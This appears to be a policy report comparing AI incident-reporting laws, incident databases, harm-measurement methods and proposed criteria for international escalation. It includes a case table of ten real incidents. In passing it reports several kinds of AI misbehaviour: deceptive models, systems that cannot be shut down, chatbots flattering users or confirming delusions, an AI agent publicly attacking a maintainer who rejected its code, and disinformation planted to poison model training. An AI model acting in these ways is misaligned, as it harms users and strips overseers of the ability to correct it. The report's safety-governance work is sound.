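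Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", and has applied since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the theft of model weights. The Code covers incidents in Commitment 9, and the Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission published a matching form in November 2025.

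California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues note that before the New York law adopted California's definition, it set a very high threshold for critical harm: 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

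China has no single law on AI incidents, but two sets of rules cover many of them. The national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a network in China. They sort incidents into four grades, and most operators must report the top three. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of generative AI services offered to the public to report illegal content they find and users who use the service to break the law.

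| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the AI Office | Serious incident | Yes, except perhaps for a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Yes | "Without undue delay" |
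| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | As under Article 55 | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Not beyond the breach itself | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if danger is imminent | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for a model's deception that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
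| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident, as in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators in China | Provincial cyberspace office; the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | Incident in the top three of four grades | Yes, but theft of data can be enough | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
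| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public generative AI services | "Relevant" authorities | Illegal content or illegal use | No | None stated |

### Is anyone else's reporting mandatory?

China, Vietnam and the US each require reports of some AI incidents. China's generative AI measures are specific to AI and require reports, although they are aimed more at illegal content than at accidents. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. The US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving since 2021. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong, taken literally, in stating that no jurisdiction apart from the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident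 reports or even encouraged voluntary ones as of May 2026.

The claim is more accurate as a description of how little the duties cover. The Chinese measures would not cover a chatbot that gives lawful but dangerous medical advice, and the American crash reports concern only one kind of product. Mengesha and colleagues are also right that the laws they do count are narrow. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of developers, and the EU's reports go to different authorities that have no mandate to combine or publish them. Most deployed AI systems therefore fall outside any reporting duty, even when the extra countries are counted.

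### An invented example: stolen weights

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a Californian company discovers that someone has copied the weights of its most advanced model. The company sells access to the model in Europe and New York, and it has signed the EU Code. Nobody knows who has the copy, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

The EU AI Office should hear by Saturday 6 March, under the Code's five-day limit. If the company had not signed the Code, it could argue that it had nothing to report, since theft is not among the harms in Article 3(49). The AI Office might reply that the loss is serious harm to property. But the Act refers to harm that results from an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a burglar copying a file is arguably neither.

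National authorities in the EU would receive no reports under Article 73, because the classification of high-risk systems would not yet apply. Once it did, the same argument about the definition would arise. The authorities may still hear from the AI Office.

Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Without such harm, a California company would not have to report the theft to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies only to critical safety incidents. The theft would not trigger New York's 72-hour reporting deadline either, because the state copied California's definition. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, so the final text is weaker on this point.

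If the company's shares trade in the United States, investors may learn of the theft before either state does. Federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

Chinese authorities would hear nothing if the stolen copy was on a server in California. A company in Hangzhou would probably have four hours to report the theft to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province. The theft would reach the third of the four incident grades if it caused direct losses above 5 million yuan, or if the stolen data posed a fairly serious threat to national security. The Chinese measures do not require anyone to tell another country.

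None of these rules would entitle Britain, Japan or Kenya to a report, even though the thief could use the stolen copy against their hospitals as easily as against California's.

Now suppose that on 20 April someone uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. Once the company discovers this, it has 15 days to report to California, or 24 hours if more deaths are imminent. It must also report to New York within 72 hours and to the AI Office within 10 days. By then the copy has been circulating for seven weeks. The company may not discover the connection, because it cannot see what anyone does with a copy on another machine.

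The OECD's terms fit the case better than the American laws do. On 1 March the theft is a hazard, and probably a serious one, because it could plausibly lead to a death. A country that required reports of serious hazards would have learned of the theft at the start.

### Choosing a definition

AI incidents still had no agreed definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's working definition includes near misses as well as harm, in line with safety research in other industries. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar debate over what mandatory reports should cover. Some researchers want them to include every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

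With a broad definition of an incident, officials learn of more failures but have more reports to read. Suppose a narrow definition produces 100 reports a year, 20 of which reveal a new failure, while a broad one produces 2,000, of which 40 do. The broad definition would double the number of new failures found, but officials would have to read 50 reports to find each one instead of five. The real ratio would depend on how well software could sort the reports and how many staff the authority had.

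Lawmakers can take a middle course by requiring reports of serious harm and of a short list of hazards that are dangerous enough to report before anyone is hurt. Stolen model weights and a loss of control over a model are obvious candidates. Both are rare, so the list would add few reports, and a developer can recognise either one without first working out who suffered. The EU Code takes this approach to theft.

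### Mandatory or voluntary

Companies that report voluntarily tend to be the ones that already take safety seriously. The company with the worst record has the most to hide, and a company that reports its incidents may look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. As with pacing, going first puts a company at a disadvantage unless others follow. A legal duty to report removes some of that disadvantage and gives the authorities a reason to build a team that can read the reports.

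But a legal duty to report covers only the kinds of incident that lawmakers anticipated. California's SB 53 covers deceptive models but not biased recruitment tools. Companies may also report only the legal minimum. Voluntary reports can fill some of these gaps, especially reports from people outside the company, who have no reason to protect it. SB 53 gives members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and the OECD plans to let anyone submit incidents to its monitor.

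### One report or several

After the hospital attack in the example, the company would have to file three reports with different deadlines, relying on the same engineers who were still trying to contain the damage. Governments could instead agree that one report satisfies several laws.

The EU is moving in this direction within its own borders. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, providers would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the sector's rules. California can likewise accept compliance with a designated federal reporting rule in place of compliance with its own.

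It is probably unrealistic for now to expect countries to fully accept each other's reports, because they require reports under different conditions. A shared core report with national additions is more realistic. The company would describe the event, the model, the date and the harm once, then answer each authority's extra questions. It should still send the core report to every authority itself. If only one office received it and was slow to forward it, the others would lose time, and the only benefit would be simpler paperwork.

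### Liability and over-reporting

Companies have good reasons to dislike mandatory reporting. A report is a dated, written account of what went wrong, which gives a victim's lawyer strong evidence. A company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents, report more of them and face more claims, so the duty to report could discourage monitoring. The penalty for not reporting may be too small to offset these incentives. Under SB 53 it is at most $1 million per violation, which can be less than the cost of losing one lawsuit over a death.

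Heavy penalties for failing to report lead companies to report too much. If a company risks a large fine for leaving out an incident but nothing for sending a useless report, it will report everything. Officials then have to find serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, among thousands of minor complaints about rude chatbot replies. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting duties may burden both companies and officials, particularly if a person has to review each report.

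Confidential, no-blame schemes solve part of this problem. The company or an employee reports to a body that has no power to punish, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The law stops courts from using the report as evidence and waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. American pilots, for example, have sent confidential reports to NASA instead of their regulator since 1976. Such a scheme makes reporting less risky, but it doesn't reduce the number of reports and may increase it, so the body needs enough staff to sort them.

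Existing AI rules offer weaker protection. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report under Article 55 as an admission of wrongdoing. That helps a little, but a claimant does not need an admission if the report describes the failure in detail. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but this exemption protects the company more from journalists than from prosecutors.

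No-blame reporting would also work less well for AI companies than for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers may still be able to identify the company after its name is removed from a report about an advanced model. A scheme that protected everything would also leave the hospital patient's family without evidence. Lawmakers can prevent this by protecting the report but not the underlying records, so a court can still order the company to hand over its logs.

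Two reporting channels would probably work best. The law would require reports of deaths and other serious harm to go to a regulator, with the usual liability. Reports of near misses and minor failures would go to a body that keeps them confidential and aims to learn from them. Theft of model weights belongs in the mandatory channel even if nobody has been hurt, because other governments may need to act within days.

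But confidentiality makes it harder to exchange reports internationally. A promise made under one country's law does not bind another country's courts, so a company might disclose less if it expected its report to be shared abroad. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients.

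## Comparing harm from deployed systems between countries

Few governments collect official reports of AI incidents yet, so comparisons between countries mostly rely on public databases drawn from the news. Two of the best known are the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. These databases are good evidence that a kind of harm has occurred somewhere, but their counts are a poor guide to where AI does the most harm.

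### How the databases collect cases

AIM takes its data from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

Contributors submit news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. At the time, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By November 2026, AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

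AIM is larger partly because it counts some events several times. It processes the news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may become a separate incident. It also includes general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. The same process reduced the 2024 entries from eight to one. The AI Incident Database can undercount instead, because one entry may cover hundreds of instances.

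Many harms never reach either database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell somebody else, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be recorded. A shocking chatbot reply to an English speaker in the United States has a good chance of being recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little chance. The Kenyan job applicant's case would probably fail at the first step, because she saw only a polite refusal.

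The AI Incident Database (2026) notes in a roundup of recent cases that scammers reuse the same template across borders but often impersonate someone familiar to local victims. A database that drew only on English-language reports would miss many of these local versions.

Counts also depend on what interests journalists. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a procedure that AIM used only until November 2024, so a change in method may explain part of any rise across that date. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares help track public attention, but a theme's share can grow without the harm becoming more common.

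### Separating use from harm

Incidents also become more frequent when more people use AI, even if each use is as safe as before. Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for comparing one period with another that separates the effect of wider use from changes in the safety of each use.

The analyst begins with a precise question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. One example is how many crashes involving injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads each year.

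The analyst next estimates the total harm and the exposure in both periods. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The best estimates come from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. If none exists, the analyst combines several partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases usually give only a minimum figure for the harm.

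Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use. The direction of this rate and of exposure together determine the category:

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falls | Mitigating | Receding |

If H is harm and E is exposure, the trend in exposure is ln(E₂/E₁) and the trend in harm per unit of exposure is ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁). If either trend is between −0.05 and 0.05, roughly a 5% change either way, it counts as flat and the case can't be classified.

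Finally, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and records which category each draw produces. The method then reduces the weight of all four categories when the direction of either trend is uncertain. For example, if exposure rises in 80% of draws and falls in 20%, confidence in its direction is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If confidence in the other trend is 0.9, the four categories share 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the weight, and the remaining 46% goes to "unclassifiable".

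The US road safety regulator recorded 537 relevant autonomous vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to between five and six. The crash count alone, which nearly doubled, doesn't show this improvement in safety per mile. The method puts a 91% weight on "mitigating".

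The result for chatbots and self-harm is weaker. The paper estimates that American users had 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, it estimates 12 million such conversations, with bad responses in 4 million. The failure rate would therefore have fallen from 60% to 33%. "Mitigating" gets a weight of 58.6% and "unclassifiable" gets 31.6%.

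These totals are based largely on figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, which the paper extends to other chatbots. The failure rates come from deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that such error rates do not represent average use, so the true number of bad responses is probably much lower than 4 million. The downward trend is more believable, because OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in inadequate responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm.

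Three other cases, on cyberattacks against large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams, could not be classified. In the cyberattack case, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop probably reflects a change in who supplied the data. Attackers also do not announce their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attacks were attempted.

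If the press misses the same share of cases every year, the error doesn't affect the trend. But that share varies between countries because their newspapers, courts and languages differ, so the error remains when comparing them.

### An invented example with two countries

Suppose country A has 120 reports of AI harm in a year and 60 million users, while country B has 30 reports and 5 million users. Victims or journalists report 40% of harms in A but only 10% in B.

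| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 30 |
| Users | 60 million | 5 million |
| Reports per million users | 2 | 6 |
| Share of harms reported | 40% | 10% |
| Estimated harms | 300 | 300 |
| Estimated harms per million users | 5 | 60 |

On the raw count of reported harms, country A looks four times worse than country B. Adjusting for the number of users makes B look three times worse than A, and adjusting for differences in reporting as well makes B look twelve times worse. Once reporting is accounted for, the total number of harms is the same in both countries. That total matters to a health ministry planning help for victims, while a regulator who wants to know how risky the products are needs the rate per user.

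The ranking depends heavily on the share of harms that each country reports. If A reported 10% of harms and B reported 40%, A would have 20 harms per million users and B would have 15. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure. If people in B used AI twelve times as often as people in A, the two countries in the original example would have the same risk per use.

Governments rarely know what share of harms people report, but surveys can help them estimate it. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4.8% of American victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, which implies about 20 victims for every complaint. The surveys behind this estimate date from 2005 to 2017, before deepfake scams were common.

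Epidemiologists also estimate the total number of cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one list has 60 cases, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains half of the cases on the second, so it probably contains about half of all cases, which makes the total about 120. This method would work poorly with AIM and the AI Incident Database because they probably draw on many of the same news stories. They would share too many cases, and the estimated total would be too low.

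Ranking countries by raw rates would also discourage governments from improving their reporting. If B doubled the share of harm that gets reported to 20%, its rate would rise from 6 to 12 reports per million users even if harm did not increase.

### Testing legal duties against real incidents

Researchers also use incident databases to ask whether rules on deployed AI work. For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases they considered irrelevant.

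They then used automated analysis, mostly keyword searches, to look for signs in the reports that someone had met nine provisions. Two come from the EU AI Act, five from the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and two from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The study also reports on another GDPR duty, to assess the impact of risky data processing in advance.

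| Provision | Expected action | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring by the provider after release | None in 77.1% of incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Reporting of serious incidents | None in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| NIST, Manage 1 | Continuous monitoring | Found in 9.4% |
| NIST, Manage 4 | Withdrawal of a failing system | Found in 57.5% |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Impact assessment | Found in 0.4% |

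The clearest count of incidents covered by a law is for the GDPR, which applied to 219 of the 480. In 92.2% of those, there was too little public information to judge compliance. The results for the AI Act are more hypothetical, because its duties for high-risk systems do not apply in practice yet and the 77.1% appears to be a share of all 480 incidents, including those involving systems that are not high-risk. NIST's framework is voluntary. In this study, "non-compliant" therefore means that there was no public evidence of the expected action, not that a court found that a company broke the law.

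Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, and 87.5% of these at least partly met Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more serious problem is that their test for Article 72 uses how the incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring. An incident that a company found itself would almost automatically score well, so the comparison cannot show that monitoring improves compliance.

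The study does show that a foreign official could learn little from the press about whether a company had met its duties. The official would need records from the company or its regulator.

### Continuing harm

Ongoing harm rarely reaches incident databases. If a chatbot slightly strengthens the delusions of many vulnerable users, each conversation may look minor, and the users may not connect their illness to the software. Surveys can detect some of this harm, but only the developer can examine the conversations at scale.

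OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of some 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Many people have these conditions anyway, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT made these users ill.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a different problem. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. The label covers cases such as the chatbot confirming a delusion or inventing information.

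| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.07% | 0.076% |
| Share of | Users active in a week | Conversations |
| What the company looked for | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | A severe risk that the conversation distorts the user's beliefs |
| Date | Published in October 2025 | 12–19 December 2025 |

The two percentages are almost the same only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure includes users in a manic episode even if they get a careful, sensible reply. Anthropic's excludes those cases but may include healthy users who get invented information, whom OpenAI's leaves out. Adding the figures would mix people with conversations and count twice anyone who had trouble with both chatbots.

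The choice of unit alone makes a large difference. OpenAI found the same signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. Another Anthropic measure is closer to OpenAI's because it concerns the user's state. By that measure, about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, but this category includes any acute crisis, so it is much broader than psychosis and mania.

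Small classification errors can greatly distort estimates of how common a rare condition is. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would give about twice the true rate. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's own models to rate the conversations on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a difference of one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe".

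Sharma and colleagues' evidence of a trend comes from a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. In that set, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. One possibility is that different kinds of people began to leave feedback.

### Monitoring by tolerance

Continuing harm does not fit rules that require a company to report each incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call it a "standing condition" that would trigger an alarm either permanently or never. They propose that companies instead report abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way, and the Bank of England requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to a service is intolerable.

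Suppose a company normally detects signs of psychosis or mania in 0.06% to 0.08% of its weekly users, and governments set the limit at 0.09%. After a model update, the share reaches 0.10%. With 800 million weekly users, the number of users showing these signs would rise from about 560,000 to 800,000. The company would have to report the change even though nobody could yet identify a specific person who had been harmed.

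A limit on sudden jumps can miss a gradual rise. If the share rose by 1% of its value every week, no single week would look unusual, but after a year the share would be about two thirds higher. Gomez and colleagues therefore also want reports of sustained increases and of any harm that crosses a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold also guards against governments accepting the starting level simply because it is stable.

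Companies would first have to agree on what they are counting, because categories of harm can be confused. Gomez and colleagues, for example, mistakenly describe OpenAI's 0.07% figure as covering psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, when OpenAI reports suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15% of weekly users. International banking rules offer a precedent, because banks agreed on categories of loss before supervisors could compare their losses.

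Companies would then need to publish data regularly. The figures they have published so far are occasional research results, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. Useful data would include the weekly number of affected users and total users, by country, age group and model version. When a company changed its classifier, it would need to run the old and new versions side by side for a time, so that better detection was not mistaken for a sudden increase in harm. Companies could also run their classifiers on one shared set of test conversations to show how differently they count.

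Small countries would struggle to do this alone. In a country with 100,000 users, a rate of 0.07% means 70 people a week, and chance alone could easily make that number vary between about 55 and 85. The country would have to accept frequent false alarms or set a limit so high that it missed real changes. Neighbours with similar patterns of use could pool their figures to detect smaller changes.

### The precedent of drug monitoring

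Countries already pool reports of this kind about medicines. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its international drug-monitoring programme in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a national centre or regulator, which records them in a standard format, using shared dictionaries for medicines and reactions. It then sends the reports, without patients' names, to a global database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden.

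Analysts there look for a *signal*, a combination of a drug and a reaction that appears more often than expected. Suppose the database has a million reports, of which 2,000 mention a certain drug and 5,000, or 0.5%, mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 0.5% of the drug's 2,000 reports, or 10, would also mention liver failure. If 40 do, the combination is four times as common as expected.

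The Uppsala centre's measure is log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)), which is about 1.95 here. A value of zero means the combination is as common as expected. Adding 0.5 to both counts stops a handful of reports from producing an extreme score. Analysts also check whether the lower end of the uncertainty range is above zero. Medical experts then examine the individual cases, since the patients may already have had liver disease. National regulators decide whether to warn doctors or withdraw the drug.

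This method doesn't require anyone to know how many people take the drug, which helps when exposure data are poor. It also works despite some under-reporting. If doctors everywhere reported half as many cases of every kind, the observed number would fall to 20 and the expected number to 5. The ratio would still be four, though with more uncertainty. But if doctors did not suspect this drug and reported only a quarter of its liver cases, the observed number would fall to about 10 and the signal would disappear. Publicity can instead inflate reports and produce a false signal. For the same reasons, a government cannot use a signal to work out how many people a drug has harmed or which country has the higher rate.

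Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar system of adverse event reporting for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and expect existing regulators could act on some of the risks it uncovers. It would work best for harms that a victim or doctor can recognise, such as a psychiatric crisis after long conversations with a chatbot. Analysts would also need to know which product the person had used. This is harder for AI than for drugs, whose names patients can usually read on the packet, because the OECD's common form makes the AI system's name optional and a company can change a model without renaming it.

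## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

Pooled reports can reveal a harm over months, but some incidents require a decision within hours. Escalating an incident means treating it as needing attention or action beyond the country where it was discovered. If officials escalate too rarely, attackers may use a stolen model against a hospital abroad before anyone there hears of the theft. But foreign governments will start ignoring these warnings if they receive too many.

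Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and judged each by its relevance, its precedents and whether officials could apply it with the little they know early in an incident. They left out an attacker's intent, partly because officials rarely know it at that stage. The study is the longer companion to the stress-testing paper that suggested tolerance limits for continuing harm.

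An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means governments mobilise together. *Alert* means they share information or help a country that lacks capacity. *Discard* means no international action, though the country concerned can still act on its own.

| Criterion | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Continue | Discard |
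| 2. Scope | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them as a group | Assess it alone |
| 5a. Harm type | Does the harm fall into a listed category? | Go to 5b | Skip to 6 |
| 5b. Severity | Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
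| 6. Spread across borders | Does the spread of harm call for international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Continue |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Near miss | Did severe harm almost occur, through a fault that others may share? | Alert | Discard |

### How each criterion works

A case continues if AI played any part in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause, and the assessor notes how certain the link is. The assessor discards a case only with medium or high confidence that AI played no part. If confidence is lower, the case stays open while someone investigates. The scope criterion exists because some laws exclude whole fields, as the EU AI Act does with military systems. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.

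Three events lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm:

- A model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals the weights of a model that would greatly help attackers, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer has no confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system.

In these cases there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely, and no single organisation can identify both the danger and the people it would harm. The hypothetical theft of 1 March 2027 would meet these conditions on the day the company discovered it, seven weeks before the attack on the hospital.

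The pattern criterion groups incidents that share a cause and occur close together in time. The window is about 30 days for technical causes, such as the same model or training data, and about 60 days for a shared context, such as companion chatbots that people use in similar ways. It is about 90 days when separate models develop the same behaviour, such as flattering their users, because reports from several companies take longer to accumulate. The assessor adds up the harm in each group and judges the group as one incident. A company can usually find technical links in its own data, but only a central body is likely to notice that chatbots from several companies have the same problem.

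The harm then has to fit one of ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. Harm rated level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") in a single category is enough to escalate the incident.

Confirmed harm in two or more countries is also enough to escalate an incident. Harm can spread because many products depend on one model, because people copy a harmful use, or because AI systems interact. If harm is spreading across borders but nobody has confirmed it in a second country, the assessor escalates when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise, the outcome is an alert.

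The criterion on irreversible harm covers incidents that have stopped spreading. The assessor considers whether anyone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore the technology and repair the damage to society. Gomez and colleagues call the permanent share of the damage *D*, which runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and want assessors to start from the highest value that fits the early evidence. If *D* is above 0, the assessor then considers whether the damage affects other countries. Few serious harms are fully reversible, so nearly every decision will depend on whether other countries are affected.

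A near miss leads to an alert if it would otherwise have reached level 4 or 5 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and some deliberately awkward cases. They varied the details of each, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

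| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users had the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Security researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders |
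| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Causation |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | Causation |
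| Russian military intelligence used AI-generated news in an influence campaign | Escalate | Severity, as a group |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity, as a group |

The team did not choose the ten cases at random, so five escalations out of ten cannot be used to estimate how often real incidents need an international response. The two Russian cases also overlap, since the planted disinformation was part of the wider campaign.

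The team accepts that ten cases cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. In nearly every case, the team also lacked data held by developers, platforms or intelligence services. It recommends exercises in which officials, developers and members of the public work through real incidents.

The Russian campaign exposed a weakness in the time windows. Investigators used intelligence work and journalism to link some of its incidents months or years after they occurred. By then a window of 30 to 90 days would have closed, and the criteria don't let assessors reopen it.

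### The Grok deepfakes

In January 2026, thousands of people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the victims were children. At the peak, Grok made about 6,700 images an hour.

Grok's role was clear, and none of the events that require immediate escalation had occurred. Each image alone might have rated only level 2 or 3, but the assessors applied the pattern criterion and treated the images as one incident because they came from the same tool and the same kind of request. The combined harm fell under toxic content, civil rights and privacy. In the detailed results, its severity is level 3, one level below the threshold for escalation.

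The assessors therefore moved on to the criterion on spread across borders. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which the assessors considered strong enough evidence to escalate. The criterion on irreversible harm also supported escalation, because nobody can withdraw images once others have copied them.

The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered sexualised minors, but this did not affect the severity rating because the scale treats harm to children and adults the same. Gomez and colleagues want assessors to raise the rating when victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. Raising it by one level would have been enough to escalate this incident on severity alone.

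### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. An attacker could have used the tokens to impersonate agents, some of which had financial permissions. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

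The leak was also an ordinary security failure, so the assessors had only low to medium confidence that AI was a cause, but they kept the case. It did not qualify for immediate escalation or fit an earlier pattern. They rated the actual harm to privacy and finances at level 2 or 3, and found no spread across borders or permanent damage with effects abroad.

Only the near-miss criterion remained. A criminal with the same access could have caused level 4 or 5 harm, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness. The outcome was an alert, which would prompt operators elsewhere to check their own databases.

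This result assumes that Wiz found the tokens before anyone else did, which only Moltbook's logs could confirm. If criminals had used the tokens to move money, the incident would have been severe enough to escalate.

### How much the results depend on judgement

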